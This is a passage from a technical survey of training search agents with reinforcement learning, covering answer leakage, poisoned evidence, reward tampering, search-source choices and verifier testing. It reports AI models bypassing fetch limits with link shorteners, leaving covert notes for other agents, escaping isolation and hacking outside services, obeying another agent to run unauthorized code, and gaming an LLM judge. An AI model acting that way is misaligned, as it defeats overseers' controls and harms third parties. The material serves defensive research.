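A blocklist stops the search tool from returning sites known to leak answers. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training and testing search agents, filters queries as well as results, since a query that names the benchmark is probably an attempt to find the answer key. Its list of leaks includes recorded solutions by earlier agents, which shows that new leaks can appear after the questions are published.

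A blocklist can miss a page about the problem under test if the page is on an otherwise acceptable site. *RMA* (2026), which presents a system for research mathematics, therefore had people review every web address the system opened on one set of problems. Human review is practical for a small test, but a training update with 64 questions, eight rollouts per question and ten pages per rollout would require about 5,000 reviews. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents that build their own software tools, assumed that its blocklist had gaps and automated the review by having a second agent audit all 60 runs.

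Blocking addresses also fails when the same material exists in several places. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, three models had copied a published description of an industrial robot, each from a different repository. After the researchers cut off all outside network access, only one of nine new attempts, three per model, succeeded, by working out the robot's joints from the supplied geometry. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a simpler evasion, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

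A trainer who gave a reward of 0 to every rollout with a suspicious web address would mostly penalize the agent for results the search engine returned. On MedXpertQA, such addresses appeared for 994 questions, but the agent found a leaked answer for only 23 of them.

Date limits work when the answer didn't exist before a known day, as with forecasts and new scientific studies. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on recent biomedical studies, turned off general web search and put a date limit on its literature tools. The software checked each returned date again and removed links to later papers. None of the 8,071 returned records had a date after the limit. However, the researchers found that databases may give 1 January when they don't know the month and day, so a paper from November can look ten months older than it is and could still get past the date checks.

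The open web is harder to limit by date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested a forecasting agent on questions whose outcomes were already known and hid later information from it. A second check of its saved results flagged a possible leak for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

New questions avoid the problem until somebody publishes them with their answers, but the policy may still have memorised the facts, and no search filter can remove that knowledge. According to *Glasseek*, GPT-5.5 could directly answer up to 28 per cent of BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions, while agents built on a smaller open-weight model averaged 1.5 per cent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement learning run, describes a cricket-betting task in which the model's bets won 61.8 per cent of the time, when the market odds implied 57.5 per cent.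 This suggests that the model had memorised some results from its training text.

Unpublished questions about stable facts are probably the best choice for search training, because the policy can find the facts on the web but nobody has published them alongside the question. Trainers also need to check their own software, which can leak answers even when search results are perfectly filtered. *Avalon-M1* found 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback messages, extra data attached to tool results, or error messages.

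### False pages as evidence

An evidence-checked reward measures whether the retrieved pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Pages contain honest mistakes and outdated facts. Language models can copy one false detail onto many sites, so several apparently independent pages agree. People can also plant false text to promote a product or mislead a model.

A false page can mislead a verifier that looks for support or one that looks for contradictions. In the earlier example, where eight of an answer's ten claims were supported, a false page that backed one of the other two would raise the precision term from 0.73 to 9/11, or 0.82. Under the binary reward, a false page that contradicts a true answer is the greater danger, because one such page can lower the reward from 1 to 0.

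Suppose a false page ranks first for a question, and the verifier grades answers against it. Five of eight rollouts repeat the error and three give the true answer. The wrong rollouts get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. As with an outdated answer key, the grading error recurs whenever the question comes up.

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, tested automatic fact-checkers with false evidence. They either added machine-written documents to the evidence collection or altered documents already there. Both attacks significantly reduced performance across several models and three benchmarks.

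A few false texts may be enough to mislead a language model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions and false answers in advance, then added five misleading texts per question to a collection of millions of texts. A language model that relied on the collection gave the chosen false answer about 90 per cent of the time. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) suggests why such attacks work. When pages disagreed, models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the query and largely ignored whether it cited scientific references or used a neutral tone.

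These experiments tested finished systems under conditions that favored an attacker. On the live web, a planted page would also have to rank well in a commercial search engine, and the attacker would have to guess what the policy or verifier will search for. Public training sets such as HotpotQA make that guess easier. None of the three studies trained a policy on the corrupted verdicts, so it is unknown how much they would affect a model in training.

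Planted text can also affect what the policy does while it searches, for example if a page contains instructions addressed to AI systems. OpenAI observed something similar during its July 2026 incident, although the text came from another agent. One agent had paused after recognizing that running code on an outside company's system would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did.

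The loss mask doesn't protect against this, because it excludes the planted text from the loss but not what the policy writes after reading it. If a rollout follows a harmful instruction on a page and then answers the question correctly, an outcome reward reinforces both behaviors.

### A model that changes its own evidence

Nakano and colleagues worried that a model could create false evidence by editing Wikipedia to support its answer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a general account of this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Reward tampering* means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. An agent could change the reward function or corrupt the information that the function receives.

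In the notation r = R(x, y, w), changing the scoring program alters R, while planting a page alters w, the state of the search system. If a rollout can affect that system, w itself depends on y:

r = R(x, y, w(y))

The policy can now raise r by giving a better answer or by changing the index. GRPO uses only the final value of r, so it reinforces both equally. Scoring the rollout against a copy of the index made before the rollout began would remove the second option, at least for that rollout.

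A learner can also change the distribution of its own inputs without doing anything that looks like cheating. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their main example is a recommender system whose choices alter users' interests or drive some users away. A search policy would cause such a shift if its answers appeared on public pages and later rollouts retrieved them.

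Whether training encourages the shift can depend on how the learning is set up. In simple simulations, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that adding an outer layer of learning, which adjusts the learning process itself, could make a system exploit shifts that it did not exploit without it. A similar distinction applies to GRPO. Suppose one of eight rollouts finds a correct answer and posts it where the others can read it. If the other seven fail, the poster's advantage is +2.65. If one of them copies the answer and the rest fail, both successful rollouts get +1.73. Ordinary updates therefore reward reading shared notes but not writing them. But if the trainer keeps whichever version of the model earns the most reward overall, that selection favours a policy that does both.

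The access a model needs depends on what it would change:

| Change | Access needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Post a new page | a site that accepts text from the model | models have posted data publicly, but no reported use as evidence for a reward |
| Edit a trusted page | an account or an open editing form | argued, not observed |
| Fill a shared store | a place where one rollout can write and another can read | observed during training |
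| Write the score | a file that the scoring program reads | possible in at least one environment |

The shared store was a service inside OpenAI that supplied software packages to test environments. In training runs in May and June 2026, agents that had no permitted way to communicate began leaving files there for others to find. Severe cases became more frequent over one run. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalized from tasks on which agents were allowed to cooperate. It often began when one agent left a note, usually as a memory aid, and others found it. This fits the arithmetic above, since agents can start writing notes without earning any reward for it.

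*DeepResearcher* reuses stored search results, but their text comes from the web, so a rollout can only influence which results are stored. If the store also held summaries written by the policy, a mistake from one rollout could be used as evidence in another.

Read-only web access is hard to guarantee. Techzine reports that OpenAI gave models web access during evaluations that was meant only for retrieving pages, but some older sites accept posts through the same kind of request. A tool that lets the model construct any web address is therefore riskier than the browser in *WebGPT*, which could only send queries and follow existing links. Anthropic also found that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, though with minimal effect.

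The last row of the table comes from *Avalon-M1*, where a test program read its result from a file that the agent could have planted. None of these reports describes a model earning a reward because a verifier found a web page the model had planted. That exploit is still hypothetical, although models have already posted to outside systems and read what other agents left for them.

### The Hugging Face incident and limits on network access

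In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. According to OpenAI, a primary cause was that the models were trying to look up solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

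OpenAI responded by separating its test environments more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely.

On 20 September, another internal model got online during a training run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the July attack had not been enough. The second pause in training lasted until 1 October.

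On 23 October, OpenAI announced offline environments for training and evaluation in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now search a cached copy of the web throughout training, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. The rule will stay until better safeguards exist. Complete isolation isn't yet possible because running and monitoring the tests still requires some outside connections. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. They found real flaws, which led to fixes, but no easy way to escape without the monitors detecting it. Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

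OpenAI uses monitoring as well as isolation. In November it said it monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

A cached web protects other people's sites and makes it much harder for a model to alter its own evidence. The cache can still contain answer keys or false pages that were online when the copy was made, but trainers can look for them before the run starts.

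## Choosing live, cached or simulated search

OpenAI moved its frontier training to a cached copy of the web for security. Trainers with smaller models often avoid live search because every call costs money and the same query can return different pages the next day. They can keep the live service but store its results, or search a fixed set of documents. They can also have a language model imitate a search engine, or invent a world and write all its documents.

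| Option | Main cost | How current it is | Same query, same results? | What the policy practises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | a fee for every call | up to date | no | real pages, with their errors and advertisements |
| Live service with cache | a fee for each new query | as old as the stored results | only if the cache holds them | much the same, with fewer delays |
| Frozen corpus | a server for the index | as old as the copy | yes | one collection and one retriever |
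| Imitated engine | processors for a second model | as old as that model's training text | only if the trainer stores its output | reading generated documents |
| Invented world | writing the documents once | its facts never change | yes | finding facts that memory can't supply |

### The cost of a training pass

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, work out the search bill for one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and an average of three searches per rollout:

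30,000 × 8 × 3 = 720,000 calls

At standard commercial rates, they put this at more than $500, or about 70 cents per thousand calls.

An evidence-checked reward costs far more. When Li and colleagues measured VeriScore at Baidu, it made an average of 33 searches per answer. At that rate, the 240,000 answers in the pass would require about 7.9 million searches.

| Who searches | Calls per pass | Fee at the same rate |
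|---|---|---|
| Policy | 720,000 | $500 |
| Verifier | 7,920,000 | $5,500 |
| Both | 8,640,000 | $6,000 |

Many runs make several passes. Zhang and colleagues trained for five, at which live search would cost $2,500 without the verifier and $30,000 with it. Longer rollouts also raise the cost. At 20 searches per rollout, the policy alone would make 4.8 million calls per pass, costing about $3,300.

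Whether $500 is a lot to spend on search depends on the model. Jayadas and colleagues spent only $120 to $140 on computing for a full training run of their small search agent, so a $500 search bill would have been about four times that. For a large laboratory, delays probably cost more than the searches, because processors sit idle while rollouts wait for pages.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SKYRL-AGENT*, ran into such delays when they trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on live search. The agent also read web pages, which a second model summarised at about 10,000 tokens per request. With a 32-billion-parameter summariser on a single H200 processor, each training update took 2,102 seconds. Using a Qwen model through an API cut this to 592 seconds. At 64 questions per update, a pass through 30,000 questions would take more than 11 days with the first setup and just over three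 with the second. Too little capacity also caused timeouts that spoiled rollouts. Performance dipped around update 30 and took several updates to recover.

### Designing a cache

A cache reduces search fees in proportion to how often it already holds the results. In *ModalSearcher*, about a fifth of calls repeated a query from the same group of rollouts. At the rate above, caching those results would save about $100 per pass. The savings grow if the trainer keeps the cache between stages of the project. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses its cache for writing questions, collecting demonstrations and running reinforcement learning. Its store of web pages also provided about a million examples for teaching the model to extract relevant information.

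The safest rule is to reuse search results only for an identical query. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, follows this rule and also caches web pages by URL. It doesn't cache page summaries, because a useful summary depends on what the policy is searching for. Caching pages saves fetches, but the summariser still has to run on every visit.

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires an exact match, after putting requests into a standard form. Search times vary widely, and the cache is meant to stop a few slow calls from holding up a whole group of rollouts. All training workers read the same snapshot of the cache, so rollouts that send the same stored query get the same results. New queries go to the live service, and the snapshot is refreshed periodically so that it doesn't become a fixed corpus.

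If two rollouts send the same query and it isn't in the snapshot, both go to the live service and may get different results. Xie and colleagues write each live result into the cache immediately, so the second rollout can reuse it. But then the search results a rollout gets depend on which rollouts ran before it. A trainer could combine a fixed snapshot with a temporary store for each group of rollouts, and refresh the snapshot only between updates.

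A cached result can be out of date even when the query matches exactly. A single expiry period, like the one in *DeepResearcher*, doesn't suit every kind of fact, since a week is too long to keep a share price and shorter than necessary for a birthplace.

Exact matching also misses queries with the same meaning but slightly different wording. When *QUEST* finds no identical query, it looks for a similar one by comparing embeddings with *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. If a stored query is similar enough, the policy gets that query's results. Otherwise the software calls the live service.

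Queries with similar wording can have different meanings. "India GDP rank 2017" and "India GDP rank 2025" differ only in the year, but the results for one are wrong for the other. Loose matching can also hide the difference between a good query and a bad one. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight send a vague query, four send a precise one, and the cache treats the two as equivalent. All eight read the same pages, so the rewards can't reflect the precise query's advantage, and a retrieval reward would give both queries the same score. Trainers who score the query itself should therefore use only exact matching.

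Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, trained an agent to answer questions about images. In one experiment, they replaced live calls with many tool calls they had recorded while writing their training questions and running earlier experiments. When the agent makes a call during training, the software finds the most similar recorded call and returns its result if the cosine similarity is above 0.75. Otherwise, the agent gets an error. This discourages unusual queries and limits exploration to what earlier agents searched for. The agent also stops after two failed tool calls in a row. If that rule applied during training, two unusual queries in a row were enough to end a rollout.

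Most of their cache keys combine the query with the question it was meant to help answer, because some stored results are summaries written for that question. This makes the policy less likely to receive a summary written for a different question. But if the software compares whole keys, two quite different queries about the same long question will look alike, because most of the text in their keys is identical.

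A cache can make a temporary fault permanent by storing an error message as if it were a result. Peng and colleagues reject responses that are shorter than ten characters or contain phrases such as "timeout" or "rate limit exceeded". They also reject most responses that report no results, so a query that correctly finds nothing may look like a tool failure to the policy.

The software can also change queries before they reach the search engine. *SearchArt* removes quotation marks because they often make the search service return nothing. The policy therefore never learns to avoid quotation marks, so the trainer has to keep removing them after training.

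### Training on live or stored results

Zheng and colleagues make the strongest case for live training. To train *DeepResearcher*, they had to handle rate limits, sites that block bots, inconsistent page formats and slow networks. They report that the agent learned to plan, compare several sources, change direction when a search failed, and admit when it couldn't find an exact answer. It also did significantly better than prompted agents and agents trained with local retrieval.

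Training on a small, consistent corpus does little to teach a policy to compare sources. But the results compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from the live web. *ProMMSearchAgent*, which changed only the search source, found an advantage of 1.88 per cent for live search.

In another close comparison, Peng and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions, once with live tools and once with replayed results. Zhang and colleagues tested two released versions of an earlier agent called ASearcher, one trained with local search and one with the live web. The table shows the share of questions each agent answered correctly.

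| Comparison | Stored search | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, average of six image-question tests | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| ASearcher, average of seven question sets | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| ASearcher, GAIA | 26.2% | 38.8% |
| ASearcher, xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0% | 32.0% |

GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch contain hard tasks that need the open web, and Zhang and colleagues tested agents on both using live Google results. They gave each agent four attempts per question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Live training scored much higher on one test and much lower on the other. The GAIA set has only 103 questions, so the 12.6-point lead on it amounts to 13 questions. Chance could explain much of this disagreement, and the two tests may also require different skills.

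In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model scored 36.6 per cent, so replay kept about four-fifths of the gain from live training. They overstate the result when they write that replay improves efficiency "without sacrificing accuracy", because replay scored 2.3 points lower than live training. The training questions mattered more than the search source. Live training on two older question sets reached only 44.1 per cent, well below the replayed run on the new questions.

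Training with live search doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Cao and colleagues tested their research agent on 500 very hard exam questions. Its score rose from 12.6 to 18.8 per cent with the verifier that supplied the training reward, but only from 9.2 to at most 11.0 per cent with a stricter judge.

### A language model as the search engine

*ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a fine-tuned language model that writes documents in response to each query. The trainer can choose whether these documents are useful or noisy, which a real engine doesn't allow, and can therefore make the task harder as the policy improves. The paper reports better results than training with real search, across several model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

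Zhang and colleagues' tests are less favourable. They compared the released models on seven question sets, using a local copy of Wikipedia:

| Starting model | *ZeroSearch* | *Search-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 base, 3 billion | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion | 39.9% | 39.7% with GRPO, 52.6% with PPO |

The two methods are within half a point of each other in three of the four comparisons, and *ZeroSearch* does much worse in the fourth. But the tests used the same Wikipedia copy and type of retriever that *Search-R1* had trained with, so they don't establish which method would do better on the open web. The results also show that the choice of algorithm can matter more than whether the search engine is real.

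The simulated search engine also needs its own GPUs. *ZeroSearch* describes this as cheaper than paying for a commercial API, but the servers have to stay on throughout the training run, so the saving will be smaller if they are often idle.

A more basic limitation is that the second model generates the documents from what it learned in training and invents the rest. It can't supply more recent facts, and its answers to related queries may contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of simulation often inadequate for long, multi-step tasks. Contradictions would be especially harmful there because each search builds on the last.

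A simulated search engine is suitable only for supplying text for the policy to read. This works with an outcome reward because answers are checked against a separate answer key, although the policy may lose reward for relying on false text. An evidence-checked reward would compare the policy's claims with text that another model wrote from memory, so any mistake the two models shared would pass. A retrieval reward needs a known set of documents to find, which a model that writes new ones for every query doesn't provide.

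### Questions that don't match the corpus

Another fault of frozen corpora, Zhang and colleagues argue, is that the answer key may disagree with what the policy can find, because questions and documents usually come from different places and dates. For one question used to train *Search-R1*, the key gives the name of the monkey in *The Lion King* as Kwaheri, so a policy that finds the right name, Rafiki, gets no reward.

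They had a language model audit the *Search-R1* training questions, and it flagged 20.64 per cent:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Answer changes over time | 12.75% |
| Question is unclear | 4.71% |
| Answer key is wrong | 2.82% |
| Question mixes languages | 0.36% |

The largest group may do less harm than the audit suggests. One answer key ranks India's economy seventh, which is now out of date but may match the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that *Search-R1* uses. Older question sets are therefore safer with a frozen corpus from about the same time than with the live web.

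The public training logs for *Search-R1* show a run that became unstable and collapsed after about 160 updates. Zhang and colleagues, whose own run improved steadily, blame the faulty questions. But the two runs differed in more than their data, and Xu and colleagues linked a similar collapse to reasoning markers. Training once with the flagged questions and once without them would better test whether the questions caused the collapse.

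### An invented world

Zhang and colleagues invented both the questions and the documents so that they would agree. They began with a network of fictional people, cities, organisations and other things, connected by facts such as who lives where. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entries. Each question follows a chain of one to twelve of these connections. For example, it might name a person and ask for the main language of the country that contains their home city.

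A corpus can contain a fact that is almost impossible to find, so the software tried 15 search queries for each connection and kept the connection only if at least five returned the right page. This ensures that the policy can find every step, although 10 of the 15 queries fail for a connection that barely passes. The process produced more than 41,000 questions. The documents and questions cost $50 in total, and the local search engine responds in under 50 milliseconds.

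Because the entries are fictional, the policy can't answer from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this world correctly answered 71.6 per cent of the simpler new questions about it, compared with 24.5 per cent for the web-trained ASearcher of the same size. The test favours the first model, but the gap suggests that ASearcher's skill depended partly on familiar subjects or a familiar kind of search engine.

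The results on real questions matter more. Across nine public tests, the *SearchGym* model averaged 55.7 per cent and the web-trained ASearcher 50.4 per cent, a relative gain of 10.6 per cent. On GAIA it led by four questions out of 103. Much of the gain came from xbench-DeepSearch, where it led by 17 points, and without that test the gain would be 7.4 per cent. Compared with the locally trained ASearcher, the *SearchGym* model's gain across all nine tests was 7.8 per cent.

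Several differences besides the invented world could explain these gains:

- Zhang and colleagues used ASearcher's released models and did not retrain them with the same questions and number of updates.
- Their own model had 200 further updates on real questions with a local copy of Wikipedia, to get it used to real documents.
- It opened 0.90 pages per question on the two hard tests, compared with 0.07 for the web-trained ASearcher. When they trained a version that couldn't choose which pages to open, its GAIA score fell from 42.7 to 35.9 per cent, below ASearcher's 38.8.
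- Training on short chains before long ones raised its average score from 47.0 to 52.1 per cent, compared with mixing them from the start.

The starting model also made a large difference. After training, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 58.6 per cent on the seven ordinary question sets, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 46.5 per cent. The experiments therefore show that cheap simulated training can produce a good search agent, but not that it is better than live training with the same method and budget.

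The pages in the invented world are also supposed to agree with the underlying facts, so the policy gets little training in detecting unreliable sources. The invented world is far smaller than the web. *LiteResearcher* tries to reduce this gap by prioritizing the number and variety of sources in its virtual web.

In an invented world, the trainer has a complete list of facts, so a verifier for evidence-checked rewards could check a claim against the list without searching. Zhang and colleagues did not explore this approach, which would avoid the 7.9 million verifier calls in the cost calculation. However, it would work only for answers about the invented world, and couldn't teach a model which of its memorized claims about real people are reliable.

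### Recorded and invented websites

*WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) used both recorded and invented websites to train an agent that operates a browser from screenshots. Search wasn't its focus, but it directly compares the two approaches.

To record a real site, their software saved the traffic between the browser and the server. Requests contain details that change on every visit, such as the time or a session code, so playback fails if it requires an exact match. The software identifies these details and ignores them when looking for a stored response. For the invented sites, a coding model wrote working pages for subjects ranging from banking to yoga. Their local server responds to each action in 50 to 150 milliseconds, down from about 1.5 seconds, which made training 30 to 40 per cent faster overall.

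The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model performed on live websites:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on recorded sites | Trained on invented sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

Invented sites did better on two of the three tests, and early attempts to mix the two kinds didn't improve results further. The training also included successful demonstrations, so the gains over the untrained model don't all come from practice on these sites. Kar and colleagues did not train a version on live sites, so the results don't show how much accuracy they lost by avoiding live sites.

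They describe recorded sites as partial views of the web that miss later updates and much of the complexity of interactive pages. The recordings also leave out difficult cases, because the researchers kept only tasks that an existing agent could complete on the recorded site. Invented sites allow more kinds of interaction but still lack some features of real ones.

### Choosing by task

For questions about stable facts with an answer key, a frozen corpus is usually the best choice. It is cheap and repeatable, and live training did only about two points better in the closest comparisons. The trainer should check that the corpus contains the answers and that the corpus and answer key date from about the same time. An invented world is useful when the model already knows too many of the answers, or when no suitable question set exists.

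A retrieval reward should use the same search engine the finished model will use, because policies can adapt to one engine's quirks and do badly on another. If that engine is a live service, an exact-match cache avoids repeat calls for the same query without giving different queries the same results. If the reward checks the model's output against evidence, collecting that evidence before training avoids millions of search calls.

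Live search is most useful for current events, for comparing conflicting sources, and for learning to cope with slow or blocked pages. Even then, most of the training doesn't have to be live. A trainer could move towards the live web in stages:

1. Start in an invented world with short chains of facts, then lengthen them. The trainer knows that every question has a findable answer, so persistent failures are more likely to come from the policy or the training software.
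2. Do most of the training on a frozen corpus of real pages, with questions that match it. The policy then meets ordinary writing, irrelevant passages and gaps in the documents.
3. Add live search with an exact-match cache, and use dated questions. Block sites known to leak answers, and leave rollouts out of the update when the service clearly caused their failure.
4. Finish with a short period of live search without stored results, then test on live questions that the policy hasn't seen.

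At the rate in the cost calculation, a final stage with 3,000 questions would need 72,000 calls and cost about $50. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this sequence, moving from an invented world to Wikipedia and then testing on the live web. None of these studies tested the whole plan, so a trainer should save a copy of the model before the live stages and compare it with the final version on the same live questions. If the live training made no difference, the trainer can skip it in the next run. For models capable of breaking into other systems, the final stage may not be worth the risk. It is safer to stop at a cached copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now uses.

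## Testing the reward before and during a run

Whichever search source a trainer chooses, someone must decide whether to approve the run and, later, whether to continue it. Because the reward curve measures only what the verifier accepts, that person also needs evidence about the verifier itself for both decisions, and can collect most of it before the first update.

### A fixed set of answers

In the basic test, the verifier grades answers that people have already judged right or wrong, using the same setup as in training. The set should include answers sampled from the starting model, which resemble the first answers the verifier will grade in training, and correct answers that are easy to reject by mistake, such as obscure facts.

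*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers accepted and the false-negative rate as the share of right answers rejected. Call them ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. If the verifier pays 1 for each answer it accepts, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that the learning signal in group-based training is scaled by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's two error rates. A verifier that accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones has a J of 0.7. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing about correctness, and if J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

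A verifier can have a high J overall but a low J on some types of question. Suppose a verifier rejects 10 per cent of right answers on all 100 questions in a test. It accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers on 95 of the questions and every wrong answer on the other five. Its overall J is about 0.80, but its J on those five questions is −0.1. The trainer should therefore calculate J separately for each type of question.

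Errors that recur on the same questions seem to do more harm than random ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training still produced the right policy when the verifier made random errors, as long as J was positive, while systematic false positives could stall or collapse training. In one study it cites, making half the verifiers too permissive cut true capability by 7 points. But the policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small coding models on tests known to accept some wrong programs. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, and the models still improved.

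To find loopholes before training, researchers on that project also sampled programs from the starting model and flagged those that passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter set, a check that takes little compute. With a search-based reward, a trainer can score sampled answers with both the training verifier and a stronger one, then have people read the answers on which the two disagree. This review should cover rejections as well as acceptances, since VeriScore's rejections proved much less reliable than its acceptances.

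If the verifier accepts none of n wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 200 wrong answers, that limit is about 1.5 per cent, and it applies only to the kinds of wrong answer tested.

### Measuring drift

Scoring the same answers again under different conditions shows where a change in their scores comes from:

| Repeat the scoring | What the difference includes |
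|---|---|
| Same day, stored evidence | the judge's inconsistency |
| Same day, new searches | also the search engine's short-term variation |
| A week later, new searches | also changes in the index and ranking |
| Same day, second search service | dependence on one provider |

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about training an 8-billion-parameter research agent, shows why the same-day tests matter. The researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice and compared the top ten results. The two lists shared 7.67 results on average when the searches were nearly simultaneous, and 6.01 when they were a week apart. More than half of the difference found after a week was therefore already present between nearly simultaneous searches.

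Changes in search results don't necessarily change a judge's verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested a language model that judged answers after reading the top three search results. The researchers repeated the searches for 2,000 questions about three months later. For two question sets, the overlap between the old and new results, measured as shared pages divided by all distinct pages, averaged 0.47 and 0.40. Yet the error rate among verdicts the judge was confident enough to give changed by at most about one percentage point. These were factual questions with short answers, so verdicts on claims about obscure people may be less stable.

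A trainer should track changes in individual verdicts as well as in the average. If 15 of 300 answers go from accepted to rejected and another 15 go the other way, the average stays the same, but 30 answers would earn a different reward.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents on the hosted search service Tavily, recommends running comparisons close together in time and saving the raw responses. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of visual search, records the provider, time and query of each search, and the rank, address, title and text excerpt of each result. With these records, a trainer can later give the judge the same evidence and find out whether the judge or the search service changed.

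### Injecting faults

To test the scoring software, the trainer replaces the evidence for both right and wrong answers with timeouts, refusals and empty lists. The software should record a timeout as a missing score, never as 0 or 1. Otherwise a contradiction check that receives no pages will pass every false answer. Verma describes a related problem, in which a reward function returns no value and the training software silently counts it as 0. Verma advises halting the run whenever this happens during development.

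*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides a mixture of faults that a test can reuse: 30 per cent timeouts, 25 per cent server errors, 20 per cent rate limits, 15 per cent network errors, and 10 per cent truncated, malformed or empty responses. Only 2 per cent are empty. A search test should probably include more empty responses, because an empty list looks like a legitimate result.

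The policy needs testing too, because a trainer can't rely on it to flag bad search results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. Most trials included one planned fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message, and a fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent. The models treated an error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials and a wrong value in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials without a fault. Telling them to check every result made no difference.

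Fault-injection software can have bugs of its own, so Kraishan first confirmed that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that the same inputs always produced the same fault. But faults aimed at a particular tool occurred in only 71 to 74 per cent of their trials, because some agents never called that tool. Two clean runs of the same task also ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Anyone who compared one faulty run with one clean run would therefore attribute much of this ordinary variation to the fault.

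*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces that variation by recording real tool responses and replaying them with a fault inserted. The developer can then apply a fix and repeat the same fault to see whether the fix works.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made tools fail at random during training, then tested the finished agents with working tools. Mild failure rates had little effect, but a rate of 10 per cent clearly lowered every measure of performance.

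### Answers built to fool the verifier

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found short, meaningless replies that many judging models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, marked as correct. A trainer should test the judge with replies like these, as well as with padded, repetitive and confidently wrong answers.

A policy can also find such an exploit by itself. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened on assistant tasks in a simulated smartphone. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference action. Fixed rules check exact details, and a language model judges free text. On search tasks, the only action to compare was the final message to the user, so the reward depended heavily on the language model's judgment of that message.

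When the researchers used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge. One accepted message was mostly nested template instructions and contained no meaningful information. The team added a check on message style to every task, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They don't say how often it had occurred. A style check can't catch a false answer written in ordinary prose.

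Froger and colleagues also wrote unit tests for the verifier. They start with reference actions and alter them in ways that should either keep the solution valid or break it, then confirm that the verifier accepts and rejects the right ones. These tests are quick to run, but they catch only problems that somebody anticipated, and the altered solutions may not resemble what an agent does. The team therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand:

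| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted attempts that were right | Right attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
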